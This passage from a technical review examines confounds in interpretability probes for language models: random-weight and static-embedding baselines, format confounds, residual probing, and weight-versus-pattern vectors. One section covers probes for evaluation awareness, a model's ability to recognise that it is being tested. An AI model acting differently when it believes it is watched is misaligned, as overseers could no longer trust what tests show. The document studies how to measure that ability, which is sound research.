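A different baseline keeps the task and replaces the network. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a BERT whose weights are random. A simple probe on its activations did better than chance at predicting whether each of 300 film reviews was favourable.

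A linear probe can detect sentiment in the activations of a random network because the network gives the word "wonderful" much the same random vector each time. Averaging the activations over a review therefore produces something like a scrambled word count, and the probe can recover enough of it to detect "wonderful". The probe learns the word's connection to sentiment from its labels, because the network only preserves information about which words appeared.

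The effect is large enough to matter. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies one procedure for finding concepts to three language models and to copies of them with random weights:

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

Models with random weights beat the guessing score of 0.5 by between a third and a half as much as their trained versions do. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings, which survive a random projection. At a threshold of 0.75, the procedure found none of the 175 concepts in the random Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in the random Mistral.

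"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version answers its own question. Randomising every weight shows what the bare text and the architecture provide. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only the layers above them shows what those layers add. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains the embeddings of its random baseline on the task itself, which is about who did what to whom. The paper calls information decodable if a probe can extract it, and emergent only if the pretrained transformer beats this baseline. (Static word embeddings provide another baseline, which is central to the view that the geometry comes from word statistics.)

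If a probe does no better on the trained network than on a random one, its accuracy is no evidence that training produced the representation, but this doesn't show that the representation is missing. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word embeddings. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's layers had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. On random tags, however, the probe reached about 76% on the untrained network and only about 65% on ELMo. Individual words were harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, but the real tags were just as easy to read, so the probe must have relied on something besides word identity. Hernandez and Andreas found another difference in BERT's first layer, where the part-of-speech probe needed 5 dimensions after training and 14 with random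 weights.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Neither baseline helps much when the probe set itself is at fault. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a deliberately flawed one, following what they describe as standard practice. They wanted examples of three kinds of reasoning, and took 250 of each from a dataset known for it:

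- deduction, from LogiQA 2.0, which has logic problems with a passage and four answer options;
- induction, from ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions with four options;
- abduction, or inference to the best explanation, from αNLI, which has two observations and two candidate explanations.

They gave the 750 problems to Qwen3-14B and fitted a probe at each layer to the activation of the last prompt token. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A two-dimensional plot showed three clean clusters, with estimated dimensionalities of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth. The rise could come from the prompt format rather than from reasoning taking shape. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the last token's activation starts out the same for every problem, and attention has to bring in information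 from the rest of the prompt before a probe can detect anything.

Sahoo and colleagues first checked whether a probe could also predict the source dataset, and found that it could with 100% accuracy. They recommend reporting this figure routinely, but here the concept probe and the dataset probe could not have differed, because "deduction" and "from LogiQA" are labels for the same 250 problems. Comparing the two probes becomes informative once at least two datasets share a concept label. If a probe can tell those datasets apart as easily as it tells the concepts apart, dataset differences are a serious rival explanation.

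They then tested whether the number of answer options explained the result. When they left out αNLI, so that every problem had four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. The option count therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the two remaining datasets still differ in topic and vocabulary. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is odd, because the number identifies every αNLI problem, and guessing between the other two datasets should bring the total to about 67%.

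Their main result comes from residual probing. This method predicts each activation from a list of format features, subtracts the prediction, and fits a new probe to what remains:

r = h − Bf

Here h is the activation, B is the matrix of coefficients from a ridge regression, and f is the list of features, which were the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy on the residuals r fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation.

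### What the regression removes

That conclusion is too strong, because one of the features, the source dataset, is the label. When f includes it, the regression essentially subtracts each dataset's mean activation from its examples. All three classes then have the same mean, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by. Its accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly.

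Suppose that all four positive restaurant reviews came from one website and all four negative ones from another. Subtracting each website's average, (2, 0) or (−2, 0), leaves the positive reviews at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative reviews at the same four points. No probe of any kind could then tell the positive reviews from the negative ones, although the original activations did carry sentiment.

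Regressing out emphasis has the opposite effect. Emphatic and flat wording are equally common in both groups, and in the regression each unit of emphasis adds (1, 1) to the activation. Subtracting this contribution leaves the positive reviews with first coordinates of 2, 2, 3 and 1, and the negative ones with −2, −2, −1 and −3. The difference in means, which had given "fairly nice" and "absolutely disgusting" the same score, now separates the groups completely.

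Most cases fall in between. Suppose that an activation is

h = c·u + f·v + noise

where c is the strength of the concept, f is a single format feature, and u and v are their directions. Let c and f both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ, and let the noise be unrelated to either. Regressing h on f removes f·v, as intended, but also the part of the concept that f predicts. What remains is

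r = (c − ρf)·u + noise

and the variance of c − ρf is 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the concept's variance survives. With 0.9, only 19% does, and with 1, none.

This is the defenders' main reply to residual probing, and it is a good one. A fall to chance means little when the confound and the concept nearly coincide. But if accuracy stays above chance after the regression, the linear effects of the listed features cannot fully explain it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length.

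They also tried to change the model's reasoning by steering, which doesn't depend on the regression. They took up to 15 problems that Qwen had got wrong and added the difference between two reasoning types' mean activations at layer 32. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, while random directions of the same length corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, so

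p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 15 problems, 40.0% is six corrected answers and 31.7% is just under five. An experiment this small, on one model, can't distinguish a direction with no effect from one with a moderate effect. The study does establish that a perfect score and three clean clusters are no evidence for three modes of reasoning when each mode has its own dataset, but it leaves open whether Qwen has such modes.

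### Crossing context with format

A better method is to remove the correlation when building the probe set, so that ρ is zero from the start. A crossed design does this by pairing each value of the concept with each value of the confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so the probes could have been detecting the layout.

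Devbunova crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual):

- Benchmark-style evaluation prompts came from three standard benchmarks.
- Casual deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- Benchmark-style deployment prompts were ShareGPT requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
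- Casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

The standard probe trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests, matched for length. The paired probe trained on all four groups. This is how often each of them classified a prompt as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
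|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified requests by their format in all four groups. Tone had little effect. When Devbunova had the requests rewritten in formal academic language without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer, which masked some of the probe's errors. Removing these answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

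This is also the simplest example of holding out a whole format, since the standard probe's training data contained no deployment prompts in benchmark format. The probe would have scored nearly 100% on an ordinary random split.

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Every deployment prompt still comes from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt does, so context and source coincide completely, as they did for Sahoo and colleagues. The paired probe could be recognising what ShareGPT users ask about. The test can't rule this out, because its examples came from the same four groups as the training examples. A better test would use deployment prompts from a different collection.

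The labels are also debatable, because they record where a prompt came from, which the model can't always know. The first line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no hint that it comes from a test. A user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks just like a test, and a model that took it for one would be making a reasonable mistake. The 94.5% could then accurately reflect the model's mistaken judgement. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, provide some indirect support. They asked models to decide whether prompts were tests and to explain why. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with under 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% in models with 12 to 14 billion. Stated reasons needn't match what happens inside a model, but if models do judge by format, format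 is part of their evidence as well as a confound for the probe.

Devbunova claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. This is the right scope, here and for confounds in general, because showing that a probe used a shortcut gives little evidence about what else it could have found without one.

### One concept in several formats

A prompt's format can affect the direction as well as the accuracy. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause. Each prompt gave a few example pairs for a relation (hot → cold, big → small), then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. They wrote the prompts in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

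They obtained vectors from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. To find the heads responsible for the answer, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed a relation, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the correct answer became more likely, that head had a causal effect. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the strongest effects. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, whereas vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90.

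Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads by a different criterion. For every head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for each pair of prompts, and checked how well these cosines matched a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for all other pairs, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the best-matching heads and called the result a concept vector. Concept vectors clustered by relation across formats, though format still had some effect. In each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 heads by this criterion were also in the top 20 by the earlier one.

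Selecting heads for consistency guarantees some consistency, so the clusters alone are weak evidence. Steering on separate prompts provides a better test. One such prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added an antonym vector taken from each format:

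| Format the vector came from | Largest gain, function vector | Largest gain, concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model write the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector from each of the three sources made it write the English antonym. On average, though, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and very little effect on prompts without examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains.

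These results support both sides. The model does have a fairly stable version of "antonym", as the defenders would expect. But a researcher who extracted the direction from one format, using the heads that matter most for the answer, would get a vector that mixes the relation with the format. The near-orthogonality may also overstate how much the parts specific to antonyms differ across formats, because function vectors are plain sums of activations with no comparison set subtracted, so they include everything that prompts in one format have in common.

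### Whether accuracy reveals the intended concept

In images, the confound is usually the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without the concept and found that their directions had an average cosine of 0.62 with those of the ordinary probes. The ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a cosine of only 0.44. A concept's direction can therefore be closer to the direction for its usual surroundings than to the direction for a related object.

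They also mapped which parts of a picture raised a probe's score. The "car" probe responded to stretches of road, and the "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The probes' accuracy did not reveal either problem. Using the same weights at every position in the image and training the probe to match the object's outline generally brought directions closer to the intended concept.

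The contaminated directions still captured part of the concept. When the researchers moved activations slightly along the "dog" direction, the probability the network assigned to a given dog breed rose about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most unrelated classes. This held for every type of probe they tried.

### Giving the confound its own classifier

When a confound cannot be removed from the examples, researchers can measure how well it predicts the label without the network, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did for conflicting instructions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for probes that predict, before a model starts its answer, whether the answer will be correct. Test sets often combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can do well by detecting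 recent dates. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events. The model often gets these wrong, so an early date no longer implies a correct answer.

Kazei then trained four classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the best of them by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Picking the best of 29 layers also favours the probe slightly. A probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer did better, with margins of 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. The defenders' reply applies here too, since a small margin doesn't rule out that the model itself could use a question's wording to judge whether it knows the answer.

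Llama 3.2 3B gave the reverse result. Its refusal margin on Kazei's questions was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise. But on two public question sets, its correctness probe beat the best text classifier by 21 to 25 points. Kazei also trained the correctness probes on one question set and tested them on another without refitting. Researchers have widely used this stricter test on probes for truth and deception. Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the advantage of Qwen's and Gemma's probes collapsed.

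## The view that the structure comes from word statistics

A classifier given only the text of a question tests one suspected confound at a time. Some researchers suspect a confound present in all text, which is that certain words tend to occur together. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and neighbours, and stories about grief share a vocabulary even if none mentions grief. On this view, the geometry that probes find is real and reproducible, but much of it reflects these associations. Decoding latitude or sadness from a model's activations would then not be evidence enough that the model has a map or a feeling.

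### The world map and the timeline

The main example is the world map that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2023. They concluded that language models learn something more like a model of the world, not only a mass of superficial statistics. Their ridge probes covered 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. From the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest, R² on new names rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and from 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

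They themselves noted that a model might have a separate yes-or-no direction for each country and no representation of where the countries are. A probe could then multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. This would place every city at the centre of its country, and the map would come from the probe's training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe was trained without the place's country. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right spot. For historical figures, leaving out a century made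 almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119). They considered this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

Gurnee and Tegmark did not run their probes on static word embeddings. Earlier researchers had recovered rough maps from word counts, but Gurnee and Tegmark set that work aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. One such study, from 2012, predicted the locations of places in Middle-earth from the words that occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot cite it as a forerunner of the Llama map in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024). They found that even tiny language models produce a recognisable world map, and that accuracy improves steadily with size. In most of the models they checked, errors were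 somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names appear more often in the training text. Word associations would explain this, but so would a real map, since a model could learn more about places mentioned more often in its training text.

### How word counts can produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word counts can produce such geometry. Algorithms for static word embeddings, such as word2vec, start from how often words appear near each other. Their vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with the entries

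Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ the probability of word i, so an entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

If the entry for two months in the co-occurrence matrix depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the matrix's eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year. If co-occurrence also falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two principal components of the month vectors are then the cosine and sine of the time of year, which together trace a circle.

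The four seasons make a small example. Let the entry be 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. After subtracting the mean vector, the embeddings are:

| Season | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Autumn | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two components account for 86% of the variance and place the seasons in a ring in calendar order. The only input was the fact that people mention spring near summer more often than near autumn.

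The same mathematics predicts that representations of historical years lie along a curved line and that representations of places vary in slow waves across a map. A linear probe can recover coordinates from these waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

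The geometry is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry in the Wikipedia matrix that paired two months, then recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which has other meanings). Seasonal words had preserved the circle. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of these words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words were not.

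Their proofs cover only static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector everywhere. In a language model, the vector also depends on the context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

### Static vectors in place of activations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a comparison missing from the original map study. He used the same places and historical figures, the same split into training and test names, and the same kind of ridge probe, but replaced the activations with static embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Each represents a word as 300 numbers, and the vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name.

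These averages gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, and Pythia-2.8B, which is smaller and less thoroughly trained, reached 0.74 and 0.70. So averaged word vectors carry much of the information but are clearly worse than either model.

To find the words behind this signal, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name varies with the place's location. Names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were more similar to the names of American universities such as Purdue. None of these words is a coordinate, but their similarity to place names correlated with location at up to 0.45.

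An average over words has an obvious handicap, which is that it can't tell apart two places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to the article and the articles linked with it. Such entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On these, the results were:

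| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

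The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama's on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors, so its typical prediction is much better than the equal R² suggests. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it a lot even when most are good.

The comparison also favours the entity vectors because each one belongs to a known place or person, whereas a language model has to work out the identity from the name. The entity vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof that, once the identity is known, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's accuracy. Most of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors arises in their layers, since averaging their own input embeddings over a name gave an R² of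 only 0.52–0.60.

### Countries and centuries

To find out what the models' extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates by averaging those of the training places in its true country. These predictions had an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe could therefore score higher than Llama's without any information about where places lie within their countries.

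He then subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true coordinates, and correlated what was left. For latitude and longitude, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.23 in Llama, 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 in GloVe. He concludes that the models' advantage comes mostly from getting the country right, which better word associations could also achieve.

This understates the local geography in the models. A regression mainly fits differences between countries because they make up nearly all the variance. Barenholtz removed the part of Llama's activations that could be predicted from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what averaged static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about where places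 lie within a country, and the word vectors account for less than half of it.

For historical figures, an oracle that receives the century of death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, but this is a matter of arithmetic. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while the standard deviation in the whole dataset is about 450. Differences within centuries can therefore account for only about

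(29 / 450)² ≈ 0.004

of the variance, and almost any improvement in R² has to come from placing people nearer the right century. Unlike a country, a century is itself a position on a timeline. A probe that finds the right century has recovered a coarse timeline, whether it comes from word associations or not. The weak ordering within centuries (no correlation above 0.14) only shows that the timeline is not precise.

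Leaving out whole continents is a harder test. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and predicted the coordinates of places on the fifth, for each continent in turn. R² was negative for every representation, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Llama's R² fell from 0.89 on a random split to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, while the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. For the Americas, Llama's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. Leaving out blocks of years instead gave an R² of 0.19 for Llama, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static vectors.

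The earlier test may have gone better because a missing country still has neighbours in the training data, so the probe can interpolate. With a missing continent, it has to extrapolate. The failure is evidence against a single straight longitude axis for the whole world, but weaker evidence against there being any map at all. If places lie along waves, as Karkada and colleagues theorise, a straight line fitted to one part of a wave will give wrong predictions elsewhere.

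### Pain and emotions without the words

Researchers have also decoded pain and emotions from activations, and these results are now part of discussions about whether AI systems could suffer. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a pain direction in 25 open-weight models as the difference between the mean activations for pain sentences and control sentences. A typical pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The controls describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral facts. One set of 200 sentences follows a rigid template, and another uses freer language.

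Barenholtz repeated the procedure with averaged static word vectors. On sentences left out of the fit, these separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85–0.88 for the freer set and 0.77–0.80 for the templates, compared with 0.91–1.00 and 0.85–0.94 for the language models. An independent reviewer had found that classifiers based on surface features such as keywords reached at most 0.73 and 0.67, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. The static vectors' results show that this conclusion was premature, because word associations include much more than a list of keywords can capture. The static vectors also reproduced how the pain direction's cosines with fear and negative emotion depend on the comparison set. But they only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), while the language models' directions did so reliably.

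For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to rule out a lexical explanation by forbidding the story writer to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written under the same rule by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. On new topics, averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUC of 0.84–0.88. They identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A direction computed only from the vectors of the emotion names still had an AUC of 0.75–0.80.

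The ban fails because it leaves in the words that usually appear near the banned one. One of the original stories conveys desperation through a man who has lost his job and been left by his wife, and who faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts, so their static vectors carry some of the same associations. Averaging them gives a vector that points towards "desperate", much as "ski" and "beach" preserve the circle of months. Writers who have to convey an emotion without naming it also tend to choose such words.

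The same thing happens in text written without a word ban. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, static vectors had an AUC of 0.79–0.82. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, the AUC fell by only about 0.01. However, he did not run a language model on the emotion stories, so the size of its advantage over static vectors there is unknown.

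### Distances between mathematical concepts

Mathematical concepts, unlike emotions, have an agreed structure against which to check a geometry. The concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) include 101 mathematical structures related by definition. For example, every abelian group is a group. These relations form a graph, in which the distance between two structures is the number of steps between them.

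Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each concept. Each concept's vector was the mean activation of its texts minus the average over all concepts. Texts about one structure scored lower on another structure's vector the farther apart the two structures were. In a 7-billion-parameter model, texts scored 42% as high on the vector of a more general structure three steps away as that structure's own texts did, and 26% as high when the more general structure was five steps away.

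Word statistics of the same texts showed the same decline. Gangloff counted words and word pairs, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and compressed the counts to 512 numbers. These statistics also separated texts about different concepts much better than the concept vectors did, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.72–0.79. It probably helped that the writer had named the concept in 38% of the texts, despite instructions not to. When Gangloff regressed the model's scores on those from word statistics, the residuals no longer declined with distance.

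Like regressing out a prompt's format, this removes everything the two measures share, whatever its origin. It shows that these concept vectors contain no information about distance beyond what the word counts provide, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such information.

The model contains more information than its concept vectors capture. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true from false statements that an object belongs to a structure. The hard cases were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group S₃, which is not abelian, is an abelian group. On structures not seen in training, the probe separated these near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The same probe on word counts scored 0.20, worse than guessing. The concept vectors also captured little about membership, with AUCs of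 0.44–0.67.

### What static vectors miss

Tagliabue and colleagues added their own test of static embeddings in the October 2026 version of their study. They confirmed that the embeddings separate pain sentences from controls, but argued that a rival explanation must also reproduce two other properties of the pain direction. One is that the templates and the freer sentences give similar directions. The other comes from 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it, and in others the user describes their own suffering. The scores below are in standard deviations.

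| Test | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, pain against controls, freer sentences | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Cosine between the two pain directions | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.04 to +0.18 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | −0.12 to +0.48 |
| Harm to the model minus user's suffering | +1.03 | −0.44 to +0.30 |
| Pain sentences in the first person | +0.84 | +0.68 to +0.73 |
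| Pain sentences in the third person | −0.07 | +0.29 to +1.15 |

The embeddings fail most clearly where it matters who is suffering. Conversations about harm to the model and about a user's suffering use similar words, and an average over words does not record who does what to whom. As a further check, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile messages so that users aimed them at themselves, such as by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average score on the pain direction fell by about 0.45, and for each kind of message it fell in at least 22 of the 25 models. Part of the fall may have another cause, because users who insult themselves also seem to be suffering.

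They conclude that statistical correlations between words alone cannot explain these properties. This is true of fixed associations averaged over a text, but a system that learns which words follow which in context could learn that an insult addressed to "you" often precedes a hurt reply.

The results also do not show that the direction represents the model's own pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and measured the activations just before the user's reply, the gap between harm and suffering was +0.98, compared with +1.07 before. The direction seems to follow whoever is about to speak. They say they cannot tell from their tests whose pain, if anyone's, it represents.

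In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from matched stories that other models had written. They then ran stories through Qwen3-8B and measured how strongly its activation at each token pointed along these directions. Near the input, this correlated at 0.36 with the associations of the token's own word, but by the output the correlation had fallen to 0.075. At the 22nd of 36 blocks, the correlation with the preceding words was 0.44. From the seventh block onward, punctuation marks gave a clearer signal than content words. A comma has the same static vector in every story, so its signal must come from the context. But a running total of the associations of earlier words could also produce this result.

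### What the comparison can establish

If static vectors decode a property as well as the activations do, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. The model may still represent more than that, as the probe for mathematical membership shows.

If the activations do better than static embeddings, the next step is to find out why. They may encode richer word associations, or which Paris a name refers to. Barenholtz recommends reporting static embeddings alongside every decoding result, and describing the kind of advantage the model has as well as its size. In the most useful examples, the words suggest one answer and the facts another, such as a town in Texas called Paris, or a man who loses his job and is delighted. Another useful test changes only a quantity in the text, which barely changes the average of the static word vectors. If a probe on the activations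 gets such cases right and one on static vectors does not, fixed word associations cannot explain its success.

Even if word statistics fully explained the geometry, a model could still use it. The circle of months may originate in word counts, but Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such circles for calendar arithmetic. Static embeddings can help show where a structure comes from, but not whether a language model uses it.

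## Do a probe's weights point along the concept?

Much of the disputed geometry consists of angles between vectors. A linear probe gives two vectors for each concept, its weights and the activation pattern (the direction in which activations move with the label). The angle between two concepts can be very different depending on which of these we use. Both are estimates, and either can be badly off with too few examples.

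### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose that a network's activations hold three numbers,

x = (y₁ + 3z, y₂ + 3z, z)

where y₁ and y₂ are the strengths of two unrelated concepts and z is something else that varies between texts, such as their length. All three are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising y₁ by one changes only the first coordinate, so the first concept's pattern is (1, 0, 0). The second concept's pattern is (0, 1, 0), at a right angle to it.

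A probe for y₁ can't simply read the first coordinate, because nine tenths of that coordinate's variance comes from z. But the third coordinate contains z alone, so the probe can subtract it three times and recover y₁ exactly. The perfect weights are (1, 0, −3) for y₁ and (0, 1, −3) for y₂, and

cos = (−3)(−3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

The similarity between these weight vectors comes entirely from z, which is unrelated to either concept. Comparing the vectors would wrongly suggest that the network represents the two concepts in nearly the same direction. If the second coordinate were y₂ − 3z instead, the cosine would be −0.9, and the patterns would still be at a right angle. More data would not help, since these weights are already perfect.

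### From weights to patterns

Brain-imaging researchers met this problem before language-model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon using a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. A sensor with a large weight may pick up none of the relevant brain activity and only help the classifier cancel out interference from the patient's heartbeat.

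They also showed how to get from the weights to the pattern. Let s = w·x be the probe's score, with the means subtracted from the activations. We want the vector a that describes how activations vary with the score:

x = a·s + e

where the remainder e is uncorrelated with s. Multiply both sides by s and average over the examples. The term with e drops out, which leaves the average of x·s on the left and a times the variance of s on the right. Since s is itself w·x, the left side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So

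a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

The denominator affects only the length. The direction of the pattern is the covariance matrix times the weights. In the example, the rows of Σ are (10, 9, 3), (9, 10, 3) and (3, 3, 1), and multiplying by (1, 0, −3) gives

(10 − 9, 9 − 9, 3 − 3) = (1, 0, 0)

The restaurant reviews work the same way. Regression gave the weights (5, −3) for sentiment and (1, 5) for emphasis, which are 110 degrees apart. Multiplying the reviews' covariance matrix, with rows (6.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), by these weights gives the patterns (28, 0) and (14, 14). The patterns are 45 degrees apart and point in the directions that the class means gave. Both angles are correct, but the 110-degree angle is between two ways of reading the activations, while the 45-degree angle is between two ways in which the activations change.

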